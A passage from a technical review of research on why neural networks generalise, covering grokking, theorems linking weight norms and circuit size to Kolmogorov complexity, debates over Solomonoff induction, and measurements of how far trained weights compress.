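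Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between two mechanisms. The mechanism that memorises the training examples forms quickly, while the one that computes the general rule forms slowly but needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Grokking experiments commonly use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that some theorists interpret as a penalty on program length. Once the training error is gone, training can still reduce this penalty by shifting the network from the memorising mechanism to the general one.

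Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, and the general rule doesn't. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical amount of data below which memorising needs smaller weights than the general rule. To test this, they took networks that had already learned addition perfectly and continued training them on only some of the examples. When that subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining examples collapsed to nearly zero, and the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. The networks had replaced a correct general rule with memorisation because memorising a small set needed smaller weights. In 200 further runs with slightly more data than the estimated critical amount, at least six ended with the network only partly generalising.

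This is strong evidence, because few theories would have predicted that a network could unlearn the right answer in this way. But grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) compressed networks as far as they could without much changing the loss, and found a matching pattern. The compressed size rose while a network memorised and fell as it generalised. The networks they trained without weight decay or a similar penalty stayed large and never generalised.

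Networks don't always memorise before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes to divide modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, memorising the training labels takes about 43,000 bits, which they estimate requires about 55,000 weights. Yet networks somewhat larger than this still generalised without memorising first.

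The reason seems to be speed. Song and Ye found that a network with twice the capacity it needed to memorise random labels took about 3,100 passes through the data to do so, while one with ten times the needed capacity took about 37. The time needed to find the general rule fell less steeply with size, so only the larger networks memorised first. The size at which the two times were equal roughly tracked the size at which grokking began. From these trends, Song and Ye predicted that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and none did at 197 or 199. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that language models don't show a single delay of this kind in pretraining. They memorise different data at different times, and delays appear only within particular groups of data.

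A network's first solution therefore depends on what it can learn quickly, and its final solution depends on what is easy given its design, its training method and the amount of data. The final solution can be a list of memorised answers or rely on a hundred random patterns at the edge of a picture, so it need not be the shortest rule or the one the network's designers intended.

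## Proofs linking networks to short programs, and the dispute over what they show

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, often makes small networks trained on arithmetic replace memorised answers with a general rule. If networks with smaller weights were always shorter programs, training with weight decay would in effect search for the shortest program that fits the data. Musat (2026) proves a version of this idea for one kind of network in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*.

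### From weights to programs and back

Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, add one blank position to their working space each time, and stop when a particular unit outputs a positive value. A looped transformer can run any program for as long as it takes, whereas one without a loop does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length. Musat requires every weight to be a multiple of a fixed number δ and to lie below a fixed maximum, so that no weight can store unlimited information in its decimals.

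To get the network's norm, in the sense used here, one raises the size of each weight to a power p, adds up the results and divides by δ^p. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises, apart from a constant factor. Let N(f) be the smallest norm of any looped transformer, however large, that computes the function f. Then

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows. Every non-zero weight adds at least one to the norm, so N(f) is close to the smallest number of non-zero weights that can compute f. By this formula, a function with a K of a million bits needs about 50,000 of them.

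The norm can't be much smaller than this, because any network can be turned into a program. Suppose a network has n non-zero weights. Deleting units with no non-zero incoming weight, which do nothing, leaves at most n units. A description of the network gives the number of non-zero weights entering each unit, which takes a few bits per weight. For each weight, it also gives the source unit, which takes log₂ n bits, and the value, which takes a few more. A fixed program can simulate any looped transformer from such a description, so the two together form a program for f of about n log₂ n bits. K(f) can't exceed that length, so n must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

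Musat also shows that the norm need not be much larger, by encoding the shortest program for f in which weights are zero. Suppose k weights in a b × b block equal δ and the rest are zero. There are at least (b²/k)^k such patterns, so the position of each non-zero weight carries at least log₂(b²/k) bits. For long programs and a well-chosen b, this comes close to log₂ K(f) bits per non-zero weight. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads the block and copies the program into the working space, where another fixed part of the network runs it. These extra parts need few weights compared with the block.

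The two bounds agree only for very long programs. With the block size used in the proof, a program of a million bits needs about 376,000 non-zero weights, while the formula gives 50,000. A program of a trillion bits still needs about twice as many as the formula gives.

The theorem has a consequence for training with weight decay, which minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty of λ times the norm. Musat measures the misfit as the number of bits needed to encode the training labels using the network's predictions. If λ grows with the logarithm of the total message length, it cancels the division by log₂ K(f), and the penalty is roughly K(f). The misfit and penalty then add up to roughly the length of a program plus the length of the data given the program, the same two-part message that Marty and colleagues used to predict when networks switch features. The hypothesis with the shortest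 such message is also the most probable one under the universal prior. Musat proves that the best network compresses the data about as well as this hypothesis, with the ratio of their message lengths approaching one as the tasks become more complex.

### The smallest network is not a typical one

The ratio of two message lengths can be close to one even when the difference between them is large. If the best message has a million bits and the network's message is one per cent longer, the difference is 10,000 bits. Under the universal prior, updated on the data, the network's function is then 2^10,000 times less likely than the best one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the two methods choose the same function, or that their choices agree on new inputs.

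The result also concerns only the best possible weight setting. Musat doesn't analyse which setting gradient descent reaches, and the experiments on training order give reason to expect a different one, since networks often settle on whatever they can learn quickly. Most current language models aren't looped in Musat's sense. But a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in does loop, and Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped designs that can run any program with weights of fixed precision.

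Another result in the same paper bears on whether trained networks are typical. It concerns networks of increasing size whose weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, the few non-zero weights are so scattered that they almost never form a working path to the output, so the network almost certainly never produces an answer.

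Random weights rarely have a small norm, even under the bell-shaped prior over each weight that corresponds to the usual penalty on squared weights. Under that prior, the single most probable setting that fits the data is the one with the smallest norm, but a typical draw of a billion weights has a squared norm close to a billion times the average squared weight, far above the minimum.

One could instead try to assign probabilities to functions directly, giving each function f a weight of β^(−N(f)) for some fixed β. Musat points out that these weights add up to infinity for every β. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and the weight of each falls only as β^(−K/log₂ K). To offset the growing number of functions, β would have to be at least about a million at a complexity of a million bits, and about a billion at a billion bits.

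All of this is consistent with the experiments in which random networks mostly computed simple functions. Those networks had a fixed size and no loops, and nobody selected them for small norms. Musat leaves open whether looped networks with large random weights also favour simple functions. The padding argument shows how they could, since weights that don't affect the output raise the norm without making the function more complex.

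### Circuits instead of programs

Networks without loops are closer to Boolean circuits than to programs. A short program can run for a trillion steps, while a circuit needs separate gates for every step. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights of networks with residual connections to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. Jacot argues that learning by finding the smallest circuit should work nearly as well as finding the shortest program, except on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length.

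Jacot uses a measure, called R here, in place of the plain weight norm. In its simplest version, each weight counts in proportion to its size and to how strongly the output depends on it. Networks with a small R are easy to prune by deleting connections at random, keeping the influential ones more often, and rescaling those that remain so that the errors tend to cancel. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. For example, if R = 100, about a million connections are enough to keep the output within 0.1, however many the network started with. The full proof needs a more complicated version of R, and it ignores constants and logarithms.

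In the other direction, Jacot builds a residual network with a limited R from a series of increasingly accurate circuits. Jacot's two bounds leave a gap, unlike Musat's, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimising R might therefore give a circuit of a million gates where a thousand would do. Jacot suspects that this happens only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular, and the guarantee is much better for chains of smooth functions. R also depends on smoothness itself, so a function that jumps suddenly from 0 to 1 is complex by this measure even though a circuit needs very few gates to compute it.

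Jacot also suggests why training might be able to find small circuits. Researchers in the 1950s already considered finding the smallest circuit a typical problem for brute-force search. Jacot considers functions where halving the permitted error multiplies the number of gates by more than four. He proves that averaging any number of such functions gives a function that is at most a constant factor more complex, by a suitable measure. To approximate an average of a million functions, one can take a sample and use crude circuits for many of the sampled functions and precise circuits for only a few. Jacot's result makes the set of low-complexity functions approximately convex, and on a convex set one can often reach the best point by always moving downhill.

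But gradient descent moves through the space of weights, not the space of functions, and Jacot has no proof that it minimises R. Jacot aims to find a measure that is convex, suits gradient methods and still tracks circuit size.

### A short program that training doesn't find

One can also design a training objective that favours short programs, rather than ask whether ordinary weight decay does. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that such objectives exist for transformers. Their objective is again the length of a two-part message, in which one part encodes the weights and the other the labels. As the network's depth and working space grow, the shortest message comes within a constant number of bits of the best that any computable scheme of this kind can achieve. This is a stronger guarantee than a ratio close to one between the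 two lengths.

For the proof, Shaw and colleagues use a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. With it they produce a transformer that acts as an interpreter and runs a program stored in adjustable vectors at the start of the input. The code for the weights uses one bit for each bit of program. They then construct a version that gradient descent can work with, in which weights have shorter descriptions if they cluster around a few shared values. They prove the same guarantee for this version, provided that all layers share their weights.

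They tested this version on the parity of bit strings. Some networks started from random weights, and one started from weights that the compiler had set. The last column shows accuracy on strings that differed from the training strings, mainly in length.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
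| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Message length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by compiler | Message length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled network scores much better on the objective because its description is more than 3,000 times shorter. Gradient descent from random weights did not find a description nearly that short, even though it was minimising description length. Shaw and colleagues found the same failure in a two-layer network that only had to return its input. Its weights formed one broad cluster instead of several narrow ones, which made their description long.

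Parity is unusually hard for transformers, so training may not miss the short program by a factor of thousands on other tasks. But the experiment shows that training can find a solution very different from the best one even when the objective directly rewards short descriptions.

### Do networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

Some researchers make the broader claim that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal prior to predict a sequence. It predicts the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all programs that reproduce the sequence so far, weighting each program by the prior. If a computable process with a complexity of K bits generates the sequence, the expected squared errors of the predicted probabilities sum to at most K × ln 2, however long the sequence is. For a process of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693.

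Goldblum and colleagues looked for a similar preference in language models. They used number sequences generated by formulas built from a few operations, which let them measure each sequence's complexity exactly. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave sequences with short formulas exponentially higher probability than those with long ones, and larger versions had a stronger preference. GPT-3 may have learned this preference from human text, which contains many simple number sequences. But language models with random weights also preferred continuations that kept the whole sequence simple, which suggests that part of the preference comes from the models' design.

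They also took tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them into pictures, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures are unrelated. The networks still had a bias towards the correct labels over random ones, so whatever helps them with photographs isn't specific to photographs.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, instead tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs on a universal computer, with limits on program length, running time and output length, and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. These outputs follow a bounded version of the universal prior, so a network that predicted them perfectly would carry out a bounded Solomonoff induction, and would approach the unbounded version as the limits rose. This assumes that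 the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic assumptions.

They also tested how close networks come to an ideal predictor, using simpler sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. A known algorithm calculates the best possible predictions for these sources. Large transformers and large LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) matched the algorithm on sequences of 256 symbols. Large transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also did well on other kinds of sequence.

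These experiments show that networks can learn to weigh many hypotheses at once, nearly optimally, when the training data require it, but they don't show that ordinary networks have the universal prior built in. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the claim, point out that by the no-free-lunch count, fitting sequences from random programs doesn't constrain what a network does on new ones. If it does well on them, it must have had a suitable bias before training.

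Newer work extends the approach. Ebtekar and colleagues report that Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) begins to analyse how far predictors that learn from a finite number of sequences fall short of the ideal predictor, without assuming that the network can represent it exactly or that training works perfectly.

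### Simplicity relative to what is already available

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and critics have long objected that this makes "simple" arbitrary. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a predictor doesn't need an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure a program's length relative to an information vantage point, meaning everything the predictor can already look up. To reproduce *Hamlet*, someone with nothing to consult needs the full text, someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command.

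In their formal version, programs run on a universal computer with access to a store of information, q. M^q is Solomonoff induction with such programs. They compare M^q with a rival predictor by log loss, which rises by one bit whenever a predictor gives the data half as much probability. Their bound on M^q's regret, the amount by which its loss exceeds the rival's, is

loss of M^q − loss of rival ≤ I + constant

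where I is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already in q. In other words, I is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would shorten a description of the data.

The proof uses a property of weighted mixtures. If a mixture gives one of its predictors a weight of 1/1,024, it assigns any data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that predictor assigns, so the mixture loses to the predictor by at most ten bits. If Solomonoff induction had access to the rival's code, one short program in its mixture would run that code, and the mixture would do as well as the rival, up to a constant. M^q doesn't have access to the code, and it can fall behind the rival by at most the amount of information the code contains about the data.

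For example, a rival that stores the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits if the answers follow no pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program can't create information about the data, so nobody could write that rival without already having the answers. But storing a billion coin flips unrelated to the data gives a rival no advantage, even though it makes the code enormous. This makes the result well suited to neural networks, whose weights may contain a lot of random clutter.

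The argument also gives a reason to prefer the identity function in the earlier example with remainders after division by 19. A short prediction method could select the identity given only that 4 goes to 4. A method that selected the cubic before being given all three observations would have to contain equivalent information already, so it could not be short.

M^q might predict badly, and the bound shows only that no rival that people could realistically write would do much better. The bound also ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. Real networks compete with other methods under the same limits on time and memory, and the bound gives no information about how they compare. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that modern systems resemble M^q as preliminary.

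### Every predictor is simple in some code

Sterkenburg argues that it means little to say that an actual predictor approximates Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, even a very bad one, one can design a universal computer and choose limits on program length and running time so that only that predictor's program falls within them. Solomonoff induction on this computer, within these limits, makes the same predictions as that predictor. By this standard every network approximates Solomonoff induction, even the white-noise network that Teney and colleagues built.

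Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes much to the ideal method. The method eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and many other ways of distributing the weight would also work. Any computable approximation loses this guarantee anyway. A theorem by Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrates how freely the weight can be distributed. They wanted to sample programs unevenly, which gave them 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that almost any computable way of sampling programs still yields a universal prior, though for a different universal computer.

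This objection does not affect Musat's theorem, which fixes one universal computer for all functions. By the invariance theorem, switching to another has no effect on the ratio as K grows, though the choice could still matter for the function that one particular network computes. The objection also does not affect the measurements on random networks. Those experiments used named measures of complexity, such as Lempel-Ziv compression, and the results could have been different, as they were for networks with other activation functions. Sterkenburg accepts that such a bias is interesting and may be important. He advises treating it as a particular bias and asking which kinds of data it suits, without appealing to a universal ideal.

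The objection defeats the bare claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Testing the claim requires naming the computer and the limits, then comparing predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues did part of this, but they compared networks with a known best predictor only on the simpler sources, not on the random programs.

The idea of a vantage point resolves part of the objection. If every language that people actually use is available in q, a program in any of them needs only a few extra bits to locate its interpreter, and a computer contrived to favour one bad predictor has no special status. But we still have to specify what is in q for a network with random weights. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest common computing operations, which isn't yet precise enough to predict what a given network will learn.

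### Simple models and simple classes of models

Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, calling a network simple doesn't explain why it generalises. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that many recent explanations apply a familiar principle about classes of models to individual models without proving that it holds for them.

In classical learning theory, a class of models is simple if it can't fit arbitrary labels. It is then provably unlikely that any model in the class fits the training data well by luck. For example, if someone fixes a class of 361 yes-or-no classifiers in advance and tests them on 1,000 random examples, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that every one has a true error within 7.5 percentage points of its error on the examples. This holds whether the classifiers are straight lines or complicated functions chosen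 at random. A class can also have a very short description and still lack such a guarantee. Sine curves with one adjustable number, the frequency, can fit any labels on suitably placed points.

Large networks can fit random labels, so the classical guarantee doesn't cover them. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that the newer explanations usually have three steps. Researchers identify a preference among the networks that fit the data, such as one for small norms, smooth functions or low K. They then call it a preference for simplicity, and assume that simpler models generalise better. No theorem supports this assumption in the way that the classical theorems support preferring simple classes, and calling the preference among networks Occam's razor makes the assumption look better founded than it is.

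There are guarantees that seem to fill this gap. Suppose a network has a description of L bits in a code that someone fixed before seeing the data. With n random training examples, Goldblum and colleagues note, the following holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network can be described in 100,000 bits and is trained on a million examples, its true error is within about 19 percentage points of its training error. If it can be described in 10,000 bits, the difference is at most about 6 points. Musat uses the norm to derive a similar bound that doesn't depend on the number of weights. For a network with 50,000 non-zero weights of size 1, the smallest size allowed, guaranteeing an error below 5 per cent with this bound takes more than 15 million examples, even if the network fits all of them.

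Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. They are right that simplicity alone does not produce the guarantee. The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, however contrived, because only a limited number of models can have short codewords. In effect, a short description places a network in a small class, and the guarantee comes from the size of that class. The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues on guess and check similarly depends on the problem, through the probability that random weights compute the target.

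But this objection applies more to explaining generalisation in advance than to certifying a trained network. After training, one can measure how far the network compresses. If the description is short enough, the guarantee follows without assuming that the world is simple, though new examples must come from the same source as the training data. The assumption comes in only when one asks why a network that fits the data should have a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible answers: the world may be simple, people may collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or the explanation may differ from one field to another.

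Ebtekar and colleagues avoid this problem because their defence doesn't assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They claim only that no available alternative would predict much better than M^q. But M^q is allowed unlimited computing time, so their defence can't explain why a particular trained network generalises. Explaining that requires finding out how short a description of the network's actual weights can be.

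## How far the weights of trained networks compress

How far a trained network compresses depends on what the compressed version must preserve. It may have to reproduce every weight exactly, or only predict about as well as the original. One can also encode the network and its training data as a single message, and check whether the network saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe the network. For the same network, the answers can differ by a factor of ten.

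### Exact compression

Most large language models store each weight in 16 bits, in the BF16 format. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the weight's rough size as a power of two, and seven give the mantissa, which places the weight within that range. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information these bits carry in language models. The signs and mantissas were close to random. The exponents carried only about 2.6 bits each, because the models used about 40 of the 256 possible exponents and used a few of those very often. With short codewords for the common exponents, each weight takes about 11 bits. Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, shrank from 811.71 to 551.22 gigabytes and still gave exactly the same outputs.

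Later work has hardly improved on this. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the limit for such methods at about 10.6 bits per weight. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) looked for further patterns among neighbouring weights, but coding the exponents in groups of four saved at most 0.43 bits per exponent, and almost nothing in some models. For models that store their weights in eight bits, *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a limit near 4.67 bits per weight. According to *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), the method built on that analysis saves up to 26.9 per cent of memory in practice.

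This saving has little to do with learning. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LCT* that random numbers from a bell curve, stored in BF16, carry 10.46 bits of information each, so they compress about as far as trained weights do. BF16 can store numbers from roughly 10^(−38) to 10^38, and any collection of numbers of similar size leaves most of that range unused. Bravo and colleagues also tracked the exponents through the first 1,000 steps of training from random weights, and found that the information per exponent stayed fairly constant with two of the four training methods they tried.

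By this test, trained weights look like noise, as the padding argument predicts for a typical program. But the test can miss very short descriptions. For example, the billion random weights of an untrained network come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The program and seed together may take a few thousand bits and reproduce every weight, but exponent coding would still need more than ten billion bits.

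### Rounding the weights

Most of the ten or eleven bits per weight that remain after exact compression have little effect on what the network does. Quantisation removes them by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, 16 if each weight gets four bits. The best methods account for how strongly changes in each weight affect the network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods reach four bits per weight or slightly fewer with a minor loss in performance.

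A rounded network that predicts ordinary text almost as well as the original can still lose some of a particular ability. Zhang, Sui and colleagues collected cases where even rounding to eight bits did some harm. In a public contest where people compare models' answers, the eight-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B had a coding rating of 1277, against 1293 for the original. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights scored 48.82 per cent on a set of reasoning tests, but 44.29 per cent after its weights and intermediate results were rounded to eight bits.

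Four bits is also roughly how much information each weight could hold in experiments on language models by Morris and colleagues, which Qiu and colleagues cite. Song and Ye's figures for small transformers that memorised arithmetic come to less than one bit per weight. Both figures are well below 16 bits. Capacity is also an upper limit, and Qiu and colleagues remark that developers usually train models on too little data to reach it.

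Like exact compression, rounding can miss a much shorter description of a network. The size of a rounded network grows in proportion to its number of weights, however little the network has learned. The seed, the training program and a few examples fully determine a billion-weight network after a handful of training steps, but the rounded weights would still take billions of bits to describe.

### The space around a trained network

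Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure a network's description length without choosing a rounding scheme. Let P be the probability that randomly drawn weights behave sufficiently like the trained network. If a sender and receiver generate the same numbered list of random draws, the sender can describe the network by transmitting the number of the first draw that does so. That number takes about log₂(1/P) bits, so a network whose behavior occupies more of weight space has a shorter description.

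P is far too small to estimate by drawing networks and counting, so Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and explore outward:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Find the distance r one can move in that direction before the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set tolerance.
3. Repeat for many directions. In a space of n weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^n.

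They also take into account that the usual starting distribution makes some weights more likely than others. They measure the change in predictions by the KL divergence, the average extra code length needed when data from one distribution is coded with a code designed for another. The tolerance was 0.01 nats per prediction, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). Multiplying the exponent, 3.6 × 10^8, by log₂ 10 (about 3.32) converts this to about 1.2 billion bits. That is some 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits used to store each weight as a 32-bit number.

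The estimate is poor because the average of r^n depends almost entirely on rare directions. In a needle-shaped region, nearly every random direction reaches the edge quickly. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends just one per cent further counts about 10^134,000 times as much, and a sample of 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss the ones that matter. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by choosing flatter directions more often, using statistics that Adam, a common training method, already keeps. This made the estimated volumes larger, but nobody knows how far they still are from the truth. Large errors are nearly always underestimates, because the method averages to the right volume over all possible samples and a positive quantity can rarely come out far above its own average. The 1.2 billion bits are therefore a safe but very loose upper limit on the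 description length.

Comparing two networks may be more informative than either number alone. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights normally, and a "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of pictures. Both fitted their training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new pictures. It ended training with a smaller volume, and so a longer description. The difference remained when the researchers measured volume on training pictures that both networks handled equally well. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

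This result agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it comes from a network that the researchers trained to generalise badly. Both volume estimates are also too low by unknown amounts, so the two regions could differ in shape as well as in size.

### Redundancy and the local learning coefficient

One can also ask how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best is approximately

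V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction.

In a network with two weights, if the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best point, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is a disc. The disc's area is proportional to ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In general, a network of d weights with no redundancy has λ = d/2, and redundancy lowers it.

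Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ determines the length of a two-part message that describes first the network and then n training examples. Compared with a code based on the true source of the data, the message is longer by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The formula follows from the volume. With n examples, the data can't distinguish networks whose losses differ by much less than 1/n, so there is no point in describing the weights more precisely than that. Specifying a region of volume V takes about log(1/V) bits, and setting ε to 1/n in the formula for V gives the result. For example, if a network has 1,000 weights, a million examples, no redundancy and m = 1, the extra length is about 500 × 20, or 10,000 bits. With enough redundancy to bring λ down to 50, it is about 1,000 bits. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces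 the true source exactly and that the examples are independent, and neither assumption is true of language models.

The same reasoning suggests that rounding the weights without raising the loss by more than ε takes about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues tested this connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. Each time, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 and compared it with an estimate of λ. Over much of training, the relationship was almost linear, with λ accounting for about 98 per cent of the variation. Both numbers generally rose as training went on, so the weights of these models became harder to round.

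The fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. It leaves out some training checkpoints. The formula predicts a linear relationship between λ and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the plots use the number of levels itself. Either relationship can look straight over a short range, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. The tolerance is also generous, since a 0.5-nat rise in loss typically cuts the probability the model gives the correct next piece of text to about 61 per cent of its earlier value.

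The estimates of λ can't be taken literally either. Urdshals and colleagues move the weights at random near their trained values and multiply the average rise in loss by 30. Even a rise of 10 nats, which would make a language model little better than random guessing, gives an estimate of only 300. A model with 6.9 billion weights and no redundancy would have a λ of 3.45 billion. With λ = 300 and a trillion examples, the formula gives about 12,000 bits for the entire model, the size of 1,500 characters of plain text. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates probably differ from the true values. The estimates seem useful for ranking checkpoints, but they don't measure how many bits a network needs.

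Scherlis and Belrose found no such redundancy. In their measurements, the volume around Pythia 31M shrank about as fast as it would for a network with λ = d/2. They suspect this is either because they required the network's predictions to stay the same, while Urdshals and colleagues required only that the loss stay low, or because their own starting distribution limits how far the region can extend. If the first explanation is right, many changes to the weights alter individual predictions without making the network worse on average.

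### Describing the training run

Just as one can describe an untrained network by giving its seed, one can describe a trained network by giving whatever is needed to train it again, instead of its finished weights.

In prequential coding, sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions and transmits it, and both sides train on it. The sender then uses the improved network to encode the next batch, and so on. The total code length is the area under the training loss curve. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, although the sender transmitted no weights.

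To estimate the network's share of this message, researchers subtract the length of the data when encoded with the finished network, as Marty and colleagues did to find the length of a rule. This was long only a rule of thumb. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this difference is on average at least the length of the trained weights in a code that gives short codewords to weights the training method often produces. In the paper's experiments on two standard collections of small photographs, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with the networks' error on new pictures.

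Prequential coding is wasteful for language models, because the message has to reproduce every accident of the training text. Qiu and colleagues avoid this with a method they call requential coding. It uses two networks, a student that both sides have and a teacher that only the sender has. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of random texts from a shared seed, so both sides can produce the same list.
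2. The sender picks one of these texts by a rule that makes the pick equivalent to a random text from the teacher, and transmits its number.
3. Both sides train the student on that text, while the teacher continues to train on real data.

The number takes few bits when the two networks assign nearly the same probabilities. If the teacher assigns a passage four times the probability that the student does, encoding the passage takes about two bits, even if spelling it out would take a hundred. On average, the number of bits per step is about the KL divergence between teacher and student.

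Qiu and colleagues applied this to models with 100 million weights that they trained on two billion pieces of text or image. It took ten to a hundred times fewer bits per piece than prequential coding, which needed more bits than the uncompressed weights. For language models trained on 20 pieces of text per weight, which is roughly the best use of a given amount of computing, the description came to about one bit per weight, shorter than a hypothetical four-bit rounding that causes no loss.

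Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. The same was true of groups of up to eight networks whose predictions were averaged. We would expect this if most of the additional weights are padding. A large network starts with more random numbers, but the seed generates these without adding bits, and the network needs less information from the data to reach the same performance.

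The method describes the student, which learned by imitating a teacher, so it gives only an approximate copy of a network trained in the usual way. It is also impractical for sending models, since the sender would have to search a list whose length grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The receiver would have to repeat the student's whole training run. Calculating the description's length takes only about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. The description keeps growing during training, even if the network forgets some of what it learned.

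### Guarantees for language models

Qiu and colleagues use a version, for language models, of the earlier bound on how much worse a network with a short description can do on new data. Apart from a negligible term, it depends on C = L ln 2/D, where L is the length of the description in bits and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. With high probability,

loss on new text ≤ loss on training text + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

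where V is the number of different pieces of text in the model's vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The bound applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model's predictions.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text and is trained on 20 pieces per weight. At four bits per weight, C is about 0.14, and the terms without Σ add up to about 2.0 nats. At one bit per weight, they add up to about 0.64 nats. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so even the four-bit guarantee is somewhat informative. The one-bit guarantee is tight enough to rule out that a model owes most of its low training loss to memorised text.

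The best earlier bounds for such models relied on rounding weights to four bits. Requential coding improves on them, and its guarantee gets tighter as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls. Qiu and colleagues found that this number follows a power law. If the trend continues, the guaranteed gap between training text and new text will shrink toward zero. Training repeatedly on the same text loosens the guarantee. With 100 million pieces of text, the guarantee was best after about one pass, because the description then grew faster than the training loss fell.

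These guarantees cover average performance on text from the same source as the training text. They don't limit what a model does on unusual inputs.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

K doesn't count running time, so it is a strange measure of how much a network has learned. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. A short program containing the rules of chess, the training method and the seed produces the trained weights, so their K is tiny. But that program takes thousands of hours to run on specialised chips, and the weights contain megabytes of information about how to play.

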